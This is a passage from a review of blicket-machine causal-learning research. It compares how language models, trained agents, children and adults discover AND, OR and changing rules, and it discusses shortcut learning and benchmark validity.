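*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest of these results to the blicket machine. It trained language models on a game in which the player proposes sets of three numbers to discover a hidden rule. The models learned to imitate tests written under an instruction to try the opposite of some feature of the current guess. They were then tested on blicket machines with AND, OR and "exactly one" rules, none of which had appeared in this training. A model succeeded if any of its guesses over 45 rounds named both the right objects and the right rule, a lenient standard. The 32-billion-parameter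 model improved from 57 to 77 percent, while the 8-billion-parameter model went from 32 to 34 percent, which was not a significant change. Both models had already learned a great deal from text, so the gain is better evidence that a habit of testing carried over than that the larger model discovered an unfamiliar kind of rule.

Trained agents can therefore cope with new causal structures, at least when their training is varied enough. But none of these experiments repeats the 2022 test of training an agent on only one kind of blicket machine and then testing it on the other. Lampinen and colleagues came closest, with agents that handled nonlinear effects after training on linear ones. It remains unclear whether an agent trained from scratch only on OR machines could work out that an AND machine needs two blickets.

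## Language models that choose their own tests, beside children and adults

Researchers have also let language models choose their own tests on the machine. Unlike agents trained from scratch, these models have already learned from a great deal of text, and they get no practice on the machine. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, most of them did well when one blicket was enough to light the machine and much worse when it took two. Adults have the same weakness, and some researchers suspect that the models picked it up from human writing. The weakness is well documented, but there is little evidence about what causes it.

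### How a belief about the rule affects the choice of test

With objects A, B and C, Kosoy and colleagues' virtual detector could follow any of eleven rules, four of them AND rules. If the rules are equally likely and the machine is reliable, the expected information gain of a test depends only on p, the share of rules under which the machine would light:

gain = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

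The gain is highest, at 1 bit, when p is one half. Testing A and B together first gives exactly the same gain as testing A alone, about 0.95 bits, because p is 7/11 for the pair and 4/11 for A, which are equally far from one half.

If the learner tests A and the machine stays dark, seven rules remain: B; C; B or C; and the four AND rules. The table shows how much information, in bits, the next test gives a learner who considers all seven and one who considers only the three that don't involve AND.

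| Next test | All seven rules | No AND rules |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| A and B | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| B and C | 0.99 | 0 |

Testing B and C together is one of the best choices for a learner who takes AND rules seriously. A learner who strongly believes the rule is OR will see no point in it, because under an OR rule B or C must be a blicket and the light is certain to come on. That belief can therefore lead a learner to collect poor evidence as well as to misinterpret it.

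Jiang and Lucas (2024) note in *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships* that people in unfamiliar situations seem to expect a single cause to be enough to produce an effect.

### A text game with up to eight objects

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turns the detector into a text game. A room contains a machine and four or eight objects, two of which are blickets. The model types commands to put an object on the machine or take one off, and after each command it reads whether the light is on. It can move only one object at a time and may stop before its limit of 32 steps. It then receives the full record of its tests and answers true or false for each object. A trial counts as correct only if every answer is right.

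The researchers tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, V3 and R1. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The researchers ran at least 16 trials of each combination of three task descriptions and several prompt styles, and compared the models' best results. Two of the descriptions mentioned "blicketness", the word Lucas and colleagues had used to make an AND rule more plausible.

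For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that tests almost optimally. With eight objects, it starts from 512 possibilities (2⁸ sets of blickets under each of two rules, OR and AND) and always makes the move with the highest expected information gain. It found the blickets every time under both rules. The language models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under AND than under OR.

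An AND machine isn't harder than an OR machine for a good tester. With eight objects, the near-optimal program needed an average of 12.7 steps under AND and 14.6 under OR. A tester can also solve an AND machine with a simple routine, adding objects until the light comes on, then removing them one by one and putting back any whose removal turns the light off. The objects left at the end are the blickets. With eight objects, this takes at most 18 steps.

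GX-Chen and colleagues also tracked how many possibilities each model's tests had ruled out. With eight objects, GPT-4o ruled out an average of 99.9 percent under OR and 92.4 percent under AND, where about 40 of the 512 possibilities remained. R1 ruled out 87.5 percent under AND, about the same as a program that moved objects at random (87.7 percent).

The random program, which has no bias toward either rule, also did worse under AND than under OR, where it ruled out 94.4 percent. The researchers therefore rescaled the scores so that random testing counts as 0 and perfect testing as 1. GPT-4o still scored much higher under OR (0.98) than under AND (0.38). V3 scored slightly higher under OR (0.58) than under AND (0.47), and GPT-4o-mini did worse than random under both rules, falling further below random under OR. The scores also varied widely from trial to trial. They are good evidence that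 GPT-4o explores better under OR, but weak evidence that the other models do.

Across models, prompts and rules, the information gained from testing was the best predictor of accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.33 for the number of different combinations tried. Longer answers went with slightly lower accuracy, and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini explored AND machines less efficiently when set to reason more. The researchers suggest that reasoning may amplify a preference the model already has, or that training on other kinds of problem may have narrowed these models' skills.

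### Poor tests and poor inferences

A wrong answer can come from uninformative tests or from misreading informative ones. To separate the two, GX-Chen and colleagues gave several models the same records of completed tests and asked only which objects were blickets. The records came from GPT-4o's exploration, the near-optimal program, and simpler programs.

Under AND, every model did better with the near-optimal program's records than with GPT-4o's, so poor testing was part of the problem. But even with the program's records, only R1 came close to a perfect score. GPT-4o still did worse under AND than under OR, although the program's records left only one possible answer in both cases.

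A model can be better at choosing tests than at interpreting the results, or the reverse. GPT-4o was the best explorer among the models but often misinterpreted evidence from AND machines. R1 explored AND machines no better than chance but interpreted good evidence almost perfectly.

GPT-4o made a mistake on a machine that worked only with objects 2 and 5 together. It correctly wrote that 5 had failed alone and that the pair had worked, but it falsely wrote that 2 had worked alone and concluded that 5 wasn't a blicket. If 2 had worked alone, the evidence would have supported a single cause instead of an AND rule. The researchers caution that a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

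One of R1's mistakes came partly from the tests it chose. It added objects to the machine one at a time until object 7 turned the light on, and removing 7 turned the light off. R1 concluded that 7 was the only blicket. But the results would have been the same if 7 also needed one or more of the objects already on the machine. Testing 7 alone would have shown whether it needed any of them.

### Comparing the models with people

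To compare models with people, GX-Chen and colleagues adapted Lucas and colleagues' experiment to text. Eight models read the OR training, the AND training or trials that left the rule open, and then used the same ambiguous trials to judge new objects. Most of the models leaned toward OR even after the AND training, like adults but unlike four-year-olds. Poor exploration can't explain this result, because the models didn't choose the trials.

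When exploring three objects, the models tried fewer combinations and stopped sooner on OR machines than on AND machines, while the children in Kosoy and colleagues' study explored both about equally. The researchers take this as another sign of the models' bias, but an unbiased tester could also stop sooner on OR machines. For example, one of the most efficient plans for identifying which of the eleven rules applies needs 3.33 tests on average when the rule is an OR of two objects and 3.67 when it is an AND of two.

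### Making the model consider more rules

If models do badly because they hardly consider AND rules, it should help to make them consider more possibilities. GX-Chen and colleagues tried this without retraining the model:

1. The model writes 16 to 96 different rules as short pieces of code, such as "object 0 and object 7" or "object 1 or object 2".
2. A program checks each rule against the record so far and removes any that made a wrong prediction.
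3. The model sees the remaining rules and chooses a move that should eliminate as many as possible.
4. The program checks the rules again after the move. If none are left, the model writes more.

Each rule appears on the list only once, so an OR rule that the model gives a high probability counts no more than an AND rule that it gives a low one. With enough rules on the list, the model did as well on AND machines as on OR machines. GPT-4o also explored the two kinds more similarly.

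The longer list may not explain all of the improvement. A program now ruled out possibilities, which should make mistakes like the one about object 2 less likely. The instructions also told the model to consider only rules in which one blicket is enough or all are needed. In the ordinary game, the instructions mentioned only a hidden rule, so the model had to come up with AND without a hint. Giving the model the same hint in the ordinary game would show how much the hint contributed.

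Jhaveri and colleagues instead attribute poor exploration to models mostly running tests they expect to succeed. In their blicket games, the model had to state its current guess before each test, so the researchers could count the tests in which the machine would stay dark if the guess were right. Models that ran a larger share of such tests solved more games. Asking models to test the opposite of some feature of their guess raised the success rate by about 9 percentage points for those that reasoned at length before answering, but only 0.3 points for the others.

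This habit could make any rule harder to find, but it doesn't obviously explain why AND is harder than OR. Suppose a model guesses "A or B" when the machine needs both. That guess predicts that A alone will work, so testing A alone shows that the guess is wrong. If the model then concludes only that A isn't a blicket and still assumes an OR rule, the problem is its preference for OR, not its choice of test.

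### Adults who ran their own tests

Lucas and colleagues' adults had only watched demonstrations. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, studied whether adults do better when they can experiment. They recruited 306 people aged 22 to 35 for an online version with four objects, and called the blickets "nexioms". The participants formed three groups of 102:

- **Active:** they tested any combinations they liked and decided when to stop.
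- **Watching:** each of them saw the tests and results of one active participant.
- **Proposing:** they proposed their own tests but saw results from an active participant's tests.

Half of each group had an AND machine and half had an OR machine. Afterwards, the participants picked out the nexioms. They then learned for the first time that the rule was either AND or OR, and chose between the two. The table shows how often they were right about AND machines.

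| Group | All objects correct | Rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 69% | 82% |
| Watching | 45% | 69% |
| Proposing | 12% | 57% |

The watchers saw the same evidence as the active participants, so better evidence can't explain the 24-point difference in identifying the objects. Samiei and colleagues argue that choosing the tests let people check the explanations they had in mind. Active participants may also have paid closer attention.

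The rule scores are harder to compare with the older experiments. Guessing would give a score of 50 percent, and participants learned from the question that an AND rule was possible, whereas the adults tested by Lucas and colleagues had to work that out for themselves.

The proposers did worst, and the researchers conclude that planning a test helps only if you see its result. But the mismatched results may also have misled the proposers. Someone who proposes testing A and B and then sees the result of testing C and D could easily draw the wrong conclusion about A and B.

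Even active adults found AND machines harder than OR machines. Of the 51 with an OR machine, 48 identified both the objects and the rule, compared with 34 of the 51 with an AND machine. Some of the 17 who failed on AND machines probably stopped testing too early. Active participants ran 9.6 tests on average on AND machines, but those who succeeded ran 11.2, so those who failed must have averaged about 6, roughly as many as people ran on OR machines.

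Samiei and colleagues also gave the active task to six language models, with 24 trials for each rule. The table shows the number of trials in which a model got both the objects and the rule right. The two DeepSeek models are deepseek-reasoner, a reasoning model, and deepseek-chat, an ordinary chat model.

| Solver | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| Active adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
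| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| deepseek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| deepseek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 did better on AND machines than the full group of active adults. It was also slightly more efficient, averaging 10.4 tests in its successful AND trials. The other five models all did worse than the adults, although GPT-5-mini came close. The researchers emphasise that even strong models generally trail the "top humans" on AND machines, but the full group is a fairer comparison because the top humans were selected for perfect accuracy, so no model could have scored higher.

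The models' scores are less certain than scores from 24 independent trials would be. There are only six ways to choose two blickets from four objects, and each model tried each arrangement four times with the randomness in its answers set to a minimum, so the four attempts may have been very similar.

Samiei and colleagues also write that models do not consistently gain from choosing their own tests. Their experiment can't establish this, because the models chose the tests in all 288 trials. GX-Chen and colleagues provide the best available comparison. In their study, models did better under the AND rule with evidence gathered by the near-optimal program than with evidence gathered by GPT-4o.

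Language models don't always have difficulty with AND. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, every agent got both standard rules right in every run, though these rules were only a baseline for harder ones. But the instructions named AND and OR as the two options, so the agents didn't have to think of AND themselves.

### Where the preference for OR might come from

GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models inherit the preference from people. Models learn from text written mostly by adults, and companies then train them further on human instructions and judgements, so the models could absorb adult habits of thought. The researchers call this speculation and recommend testing it.

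The idea fits a broader argument in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) that language models can make causal inferences only because they detect patterns in text and pictures produced by people, who do understand causes. If so, a model might pick up people's mistakes in the same way.

The resemblance to adults is weaker than it first appeared. Adults did much better on AND machines when they ran the tests than when they watched, so their difficulty depends partly on the situation. The models in the text game also ran their own tests, yet most still had trouble. In the experiment by Samiei and colleagues, the gap between OR and AND also varied widely, from 8 percentage points for GPT-5 to 27 for adults and 67 for deepseek-reasoner. These models all learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so that alone can't explain why their gaps differ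 so much.

Later training also seems to matter. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same pretrained model, so they shared the same initial training on text, but only R1 interpreted the near-optimal program's AND evidence almost perfectly. R1's further training on reasoning largely kept any preference left by the initial training from affecting those answers.

Two learners can also make the same mistake for different reasons. In the text game, each object had a 90 percent chance of starting on the floor. Putting objects on the machine one at a time, the obvious approach, works well under OR but reveals little under AND. An OR machine lights up when any blicket is on it, while an AND machine stays dark if any blicket is missing. If all the objects started on the machine, taking them off one at a time would therefore work as well under AND as adding them does under OR. The random program can't have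 inherited anything from human text, so its lower score under AND may come from the starting position. Starting some games with a full machine would show how much of the models' gap between OR and AND also comes from the starting position.

The starting position can't explain why models chose OR when they only read finished trials. In that case, they may have learned something true about the world. *When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)* (Gopnik, Griffiths and Lucas, 2015) suggests that adults may be worse than children at learning unusual rules partly because their greater knowledge makes them less open to new ideas. The same could be true of language models. If most switches and keys in a model's training text work by themselves, the model will learn to predict single causes, even if the people who wrote the text had no bias.

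Models don't share every human bias about causes. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 models questions that 48 students had answered in an earlier experiment. The questions described two independent causes, either of which could produce an effect, and asked how likely one of the variables was, given what was known about the others.

One well-known human bias is weak explaining away. If an effect has occurred and one possible cause is known to be present, the other cause becomes less likely, because the effect no longer needs it. The researchers measured this as

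EA = Pr(C₁ | E, not C₂) − Pr(C₁ | E, C₂),

where E is the effect and C₁ and C₂ are the causes. If each cause always produces the effect, nothing else does, and each is present half the time, EA should be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The students' average was only about 0.1, while most models scored much higher. The students also tended to let the presence of one cause change their estimate of the other when they knew nothing about the effect, even though the description said that the causes were independent. Most models didn't.

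These results are evidence against the idea that models absorb human causal biases wholesale, but they don't rule out that models inherited the preference for OR in particular. The questions in effect described an OR rule, and applying an OR rule strictly produces strong explaining away. The models may have done well partly because the rule was the kind they already favour.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, come closest to tracing biases to their source. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each further on its own instruction set and on the other's. They then measured 32 biases, such as changing an answer because of how a question is worded. Models with the same initial training had more similar biases than models with the same instructions.

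This suggests that many biases begin in the initial training. But OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in the text they learned from, so the experiment can't show that the text was responsible. It also didn't measure any preference for one kind of causal rule.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have traced the preference for OR to training data. A direct test would train two copies of the same model on texts that differ only in how often an effect needs several causes at once. If the copy trained on more single-cause texts also did worse on AND machines, that would be good evidence that the preference comes from the text. Researchers would also have to separate how people reason about causes from how often a single cause is enough in the world they write about to show that the preference comes from human bias.

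## Rules that change, larger rule sets and unreliable evidence

A standard blicket machine follows a fixed AND or OR rule and never misfires. Now that strong models can solve such machines, researchers have started to drop these assumptions. Scores on the new variants range from zero to nearly 100 percent, partly because of real differences between models and partly because of what the researchers told the models and how they marked the answers.

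### What a list of rules gives away

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (April 2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the blickets and the rule in every standard game. It chose its own tests, but its instructions said the rule was either AND or OR and explained both.

Knowing that the rule must be AND or OR can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Five objects can form 31 combinations. If each combination might either light the machine or leave it dark, there are 2³¹ possible rules, about two billion, and you would have to test all 31 combinations to be sure which rule was right. If the rule must be AND or OR, only 57 possibilities remain (31 OR rules, and 26 AND rules that need two or more objects). Telling them apart could take as few as six tests, since log₂ 57 is about 5.8.

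People and models try simple rules first rather than searching through two billion. But a model that is given the list can skip a step that many models in GX-Chen and colleagues' game found hard, which was considering that the rule might be AND. It can also tell when to stop testing. If A and B work together but not alone, a model that knows the list can rule out "any two objects will do" without testing it.

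Jhaveri and colleagues measured how much a list of candidate rules helps in their number game, where the player looks for a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Without a list, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B found the rule in 21 percent of games and Qwen3-32B in 41 percent. With one, they succeeded in 69 and 77 percent, although they had only four tests instead of 45. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because a player with five guesses at twelve candidates would succeed 42 percent of the time by luck. The games with a list also used a different set of problems.

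### A rule that changes without warning

The main experiment in *Separable Pathways* uses a machine whose rule changes during the test. It starts with an AND rule, so it lights up only when the model tries A and B together. After it has lit up a set number of times, usually three, it switches to a new rule, such as C alone, with no signal to the model. The next time the model tries A and B, the machine stays dark.

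A model that answers "A and B" after lighting the machine twice is correct because the rule hasn't changed yet. If it lights the machine a third time before giving the same answer, it is wrong because the rule has just changed, even though it had no way to know. Neither episode tests whether the model can cope with a change, so the researchers also report accuracy on only the episodes in which the machine lit up again after the change.

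A model can get a higher overall score by testing less. When the researchers delayed the rule change until the fifth light, Sonnet 4.5 working unaided got all 50 episodes right, because in 47 of them it answered before the change. A more thorough agent triggered the change more often and got only 42 right.

The researchers compared the unaided model with two agents built around it. One had a plan with four stages: test single objects, test combinations, weigh the evidence, and verify. The other had the same plan and a monitor, a smaller model that checked whether a rule had stopped working. If so, the monitor added a new stage to the plan and sent the agent a message that the rule appeared to have changed.

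The table covers an easy new rule and a hard one. The episodes missing from the middle columns ended before the rule changed, and the agents got all of them right.

| New rule | Agent | Correct, all episodes | Stopped at the change | Lit the machine again | Correct, of those that lit it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | Unaided | 96 of 110 | 12 | 81 | 79 (97.5%) |
| C alone | Plan | 85 of 110 | 24 | 75 | 74 (98.7%) |
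| C alone | Plan and monitor | 98 of 110 | 10 | 96 | 94 (97.9%) |
| C, D and E together | Unaided | 35 of 50 | 7 | 30 | 22 (73.3%) |
| C, D and E together | Plan | 34 of 50 | 14 | 33 | 31 (93.9%) |
| C, D and E together | Plan and monitor | 45 of 50 | 3 | 43 | 41 (95.3%) |

With the easy rule, all three agents scored near 98 percent once they had lit the machine again. Their scores differed more with the hard rule. In a preliminary run, the unaided model scored 80 percent and the agent with the plan and monitor scored 100 percent. In the larger run shown in the table, the unaided model scored 73 percent.

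The unaided model made 15 errors in the larger run. In seven, it stopped testing when the rule changed and gave the old answer, A and B. In the other eight, it named all five objects as blickets. The machine does light up under the new rule when all five are on it, so the model had probably found a combination that worked and stopped there. Taking off A, and then B, would have shown that neither was needed. The plan may have helped mostly by reminding the model to make that kind of check.

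The figures in the last column need caution because an episode counts only if the machine lit up after the change, which means that the agent had already found a combination that works under the new rule. An agent that saw A and B fail, ignored it and answered "A and B" would be counted as "stopped at the change", as if it had seen no failure. The monitor's results suggest that this happened. The monitor is supposed to react only when a working rule fails, yet it cut the "stopped at the change" episodes from 14 to 3. If the agents without it had seen no failure, it would have had nothing to react to, unless it was raising false alarms.

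The researchers also chose this measure after seeing some of the data. In their fourth run, they noticed the problem of episodes that stop at the change, and they then applied the new measure to all the runs. The advantage of the plan over no plan has a p-value of 0.038, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. One more correct episode by the unaided model would have raised it to about 0.07. All four authors list an affiliation with Amigo AI, which builds such agents. They adjusted both the agents and the test over more than eleven runs, and they acknowledge that the agents may have come to fit this particular test.

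The paper presents the results as evidence that the right architecture lets an agent expand the set of explanations it can consider. This evidence is weak, because the designers had already written a rule change into the monitor, and the paper concedes that the agents select from prepared possibilities. The unaided model, which had no monitor, still worked out the easy new rule in 79 of 81 episodes. Its instructions didn't mention a change, so those episodes are better evidence of flexibility than anything the monitor did.

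The scaffolding didn't clearly help when the objects had to be placed in a particular order, such as A before B, to light the machine. With four objects and 100 actions, the unaided model got 20 percent right and the agent with plan and monitor got 30 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that order is trivial to discover with few objects and intractable with more. The number of objects can't be the whole explanation, though, because they also list near-perfect scores on an order-dependent rule from an earlier run with five objects.

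### Rules beyond AND and OR

Jhaveri and colleagues used a larger set of rules instead of changing the rule midway. Their machine could follow AND, OR or "exactly one", meaning it lights only when a single blicket is on it. Each of the 192 games had four or eight objects, two or three of them blickets. The instructions mentioned a hidden rule but didn't list the possible rules, and the model had to describe the rule in its own words.

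To measure how far models favour tests that they expect to succeed, the researchers borrowed a ratio from Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, in which people saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and tried to discover the rule behind them. A test is compatible if the model's current guess predicts that the machine will light, and incompatible if it predicts that the machine will stay dark. The measure is

I:C = (total incompatible tests) / (total compatible tests),

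added up over all games, and in each game only until the model first guesses correctly. A ratio of 0.5 means that a third of the tests were ones the model expected to leave the machine dark.

The table shows each model's ratio and the share of blicket games it solved, both with ordinary instructions and with added advice to test the opposite of some feature of its current guess.

| Model | Solved | Solved with advice | Ratio | Ratio with advice |
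|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11% | 19% | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 25% | 20% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 56% | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78% | 82% | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 32% | 40% | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 50% | 61% | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 57% | 86% | 0.54 | 1.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B, reasoning | 41% | 43% | 0.43 | 0.57 |
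| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 80% | 82% | 0.89 | 1.30 |

The advice helped every model that reasoned before answering, but Qwen3-32B gained far more than the rest. Among the models that didn't reason first, two improved and two got worse. Without the advice, reasoning helped the two smaller Qwen3 models but slightly hurt Qwen3-32B's performance.

The researchers tested another remedy only in the number game, because a guess about blickets has no clear opposite. The player looks for two rules at once, one for the sets that fit and one for the sets that don't, so a "no" for the first rule counts as a "yes" for the second. This raised the success rate of reasoning models by about 15 percentage points but lowered that of other models by 6.

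Models with higher ratios solved more blicket games, but the ratio is a poor guide to whether a particular test is useful. Suppose the machine lights when exactly one of A and B is on it, and the model guesses "A or B". Only a test with both objects on the machine can prove that guess wrong. But the machine should light in that test if the guess is right, so the test counts as compatible and therefore as a sign of bias. Jhaveri and colleagues mention this general weakness, which Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987, and reply that the hidden rules in their number game are mostly broad. That reply doesn't apply to "exactly one", which is narrower than the OR rule a model is likely to guess first.

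The correlation could also run partly in the other direction. A game that the model never solves contributes all 45 of its tests to the ratio, while a solved game contributes only the tests before the first correct guess. A model that gets stuck on a wrong guess and keeps repeating the same kind of test will lower its ratio. The experiment with the added advice is stronger evidence because the researchers changed how the models tested and then saw more successes.

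Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues (2024) had removed the list of rules earlier, in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*. They turned ACRE, the picture benchmark, into a game described in words. The player sees eight objects set off the machine together and then runs seven tests of its own. It must then predict whether each possible combination of the eight will set off the machine. The rule is always OR, but the player isn't told this, so it may consider rules based on colour, material or the number of objects.

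A language model playing by itself solved none of the 20 games perfectly, even though its accuracy on the combinations averaged 83 percent. If three of the eight objects are blickets, always predicting "on" would score higher, at 87.5 percent, because seven out of eight combinations contain at least one blicket.

The researchers' best method solved 35 percent of the games. It keeps a pool of possible rules written in English, has GPT-4 Turbo revise the ones that fit the results worst, and picks the test with the highest expected information gain. Solving every game may be impossible, because eight objects allow 255 sets of blickets and seven yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 128 of them. If all the sets were equally likely, a perfect player who knew the rule was OR would succeed only about half the time.

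The language model was again weak at choosing tests. In a related game about arrangements of coloured blocks, the researchers kept the same pool of possible rules and changed only how the tests were chosen. The player predicted 6.55 of 8 new arrangements correctly with tests chosen for information gain, 5.84 with random tests, and 4.72 when the language model chose them by itself, compared with 4 for guessing.

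### When the evidence is unreliable

*Separable Pathways* also includes an AND machine that lights up only 70 percent of the time when the right objects are on it. The three agents each got between 73 and 77 percent of these games right. The monitor detected inconsistent results in 77 percent of the games, but this didn't improve accuracy.

A single failure on such a machine is weak evidence against a pair of objects, because even the right pair fails 30 percent of the time. Testing each pair three times reduces the chance that the right pair fails every test to 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, but five objects make ten pairs, and the agents had a limited number of actions. Their error rates of 23 to 27 percent are close to what testing each pair once would give, though accuracy alone isn't enough to establish that they did this.

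Expecting failures hurts performance when the evidence is reliable. Piriyakulkij and colleagues tried a version of their method that allowed rules to hold only most of the time. It solved 15 percent of the interactive ACRE games, compared with 35 percent for the version that treated rules as strict. But it matched people's answers much better in the game with coloured blocks, where people seem to allow for exceptions even though the game has none.

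Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, analysed how children deal with unreliable results in a different puzzle, one without a blicket machine. Children aged seven to ten had five minutes to open five locked boxes with 13 keys. First they watched a teacher open the red box with a red key and explain that colours must match. In fact, the number on the key had to match the number of shapes on the box. The red key matched the red box in both ways, so the demonstration confounded the two rules. Even the right key sometimes failed to open its box.

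Of the 100 children, 66 percent opened every box, but only 15 percent then applied the number rule to new boxes. Many had found the right keys by trial and error. As with the machine that changes its rule, success at the task was weak evidence that a child understood it.

Qin and colleagues modelled the children's reasoning with a number ρ, the learner's estimate of how often a correct key works. When a key fails in a lock that a rule says it should open, the model multiplies the weight of that rule by 1 − ρ. A learner who thinks correct keys always work has a ρ of 1 and drops the rule after one failure. If ρ is 0.7, the rule keeps 30 percent of its weight, so it makes sense to try the same key again, as children often did. The model that best fitted the children's progress allowed for unreliable keys and could also invent new rules along the way. But allowing for unreliable keys made no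 significant difference to how well the models predicted which key a child would try next.

They then had language models write possible rules as short programs, while a separate procedure chose which key to try. DeepSeek V3.2 never found the number rule, even with reliable keys and a full description of the boxes. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 could find it, but they too sometimes opened all the boxes without it. All the models began with the colour rule they had been taught, whereas 21 of the children ignored it on their first try. The language models proposed only simple matches of colour, shape or number. They never proposed, for example, that the rule might change after ten attempts, which is close to what happens in *Separable Pathways*. The researchers warn against treating these programs as models of how children think, and note that the puzzle may have been in the language models' training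 data.

### Why some models fail and others score 100 percent

Sonnet 4.5's perfect score seems to conflict with the 2025 results, in which most models struggled with AND, but the experiments differ in several ways.

| Experiment | Models | Objects | Were the rules named? | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GX-Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and others | 4 or 8 | No | Every object right |
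| Piriyakulkij and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 | No | Every combination predicted |
| Jhaveri and colleagues | Open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters | 4 or 8 | No | Objects and rule right in any of the guesses |
| *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* | Sonnet 4.5 | 3 to 5 | Yes | Objects and rule right in one final answer |

The choice of model affects the results. Samiei and colleagues gave six models the same game, and GPT-5 solved nearly all of the AND machines while deepseek-chat solved almost none. Because the game was the same, differences in objects or scoring cannot explain the gap.

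The number of objects also matters, at least for weaker models. The models GX-Chen and colleagues tested did worse with eight objects than with four. Sonnet 4.5 has no published score with eight objects. Its standard games had at most five, and it could take 50 or more actions, far more than the minimum needed to distinguish 57 possibilities.

Scoring explains only some of the differences in results. Jhaveri and colleagues gave credit for a correct guess at any point in the game, which is more generous than requiring one final answer, yet most of their models still did much worse than Sonnet 4.5. Scoring made a large difference in the interactive ACRE game, where a single wrong prediction out of more than 200 meant failing the whole game.

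The effect of naming the rules is the hardest to judge. Kosoy and colleagues found that children with an OR machine tried more combinations if they had seen examples of both rules (5.4 on average, compared with 3.7), and the number game suggests a large effect in language models. But nobody appears to have tested a strong model on a blicket machine with and without the list of rules, changing nothing else. The 100 percent result therefore shows that Sonnet 4.5 can choose tests and draw conclusions when it knows that the answer is AND or OR, but not that it would have thought of AND without help. Running the standard games again without the two lines of instructions that name the rules would test this, and the shortest games in *Separable Pathways* cost about 17 cents each.

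## Does a high score show causal reasoning?

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard blicket game. That score is evidence that the model reasons about causes only if a system that doesn't would probably have scored lower. Bayes' rule puts it this way:

odds after the test = odds before × Pr(pass | reasons about causes) / Pr(pass | does something easier).

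Suppose a system that works out causes passes a test 95 percent of the time, and one that only remembers the published experiment passes 90 percent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is working out causes rather than remembering by about 1.06, which is almost no evidence. Suppose changing the puzzle so that the remembered answer is wrong lowers the second system's pass rate to 5 percent and leaves the first's unchanged. A pass then multiplies those odds by 19.

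The same score can mean different things for a child and a language model. The model may be recalling psychology papers that describe the test, a possibility researchers don't have to rule out for a four-year-old.

### Shortcuts and validity

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by slight differences in wall colour, though rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint. Once the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats could no longer tell the colours apart.

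Neural networks can also score well by using a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues trained one to tell stars from moons in pictures. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons were in the other two. The network did well on new pictures arranged the same way but did no better than chance when the shapes changed corners, because it had learned the positions. More pictures from the same source could not have exposed this, since the shortcut works on them too. The same limit applies to ACRE's ordinary split and to new puzzles from the generator that Stojanovski and colleagues published.

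Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers not to credit a system with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains its behaviour. They based this rule on the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's 1903 advice about animals.

Morgan's rule is harder to apply to blicket tests than to experiments on rats. Elimination is simple, since four steps solve all of ACRE, and memorising thousands of layouts would be more elaborate. It isn't obvious which explanation Morgan would have preferred. The rule works better as a way to assign the burden of proof. Whoever claims the ability should test the rival explanations, though an untested rival may still be false.

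*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes shortcuts that exist in the world from those introduced by data collection. The preference for OR rules may be of the first kind, because in daily life one cause is often enough to produce an effect. ACRE's fixed share of "undetermined" answers is of the second kind, and a designer could remove it. The paper also notes that machine learning researchers often call shortcuts "confounders", which adds a third meaning to the two that statisticians and child psychologists use.

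AI benchmarks in general often lack good evidence of validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 percent of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

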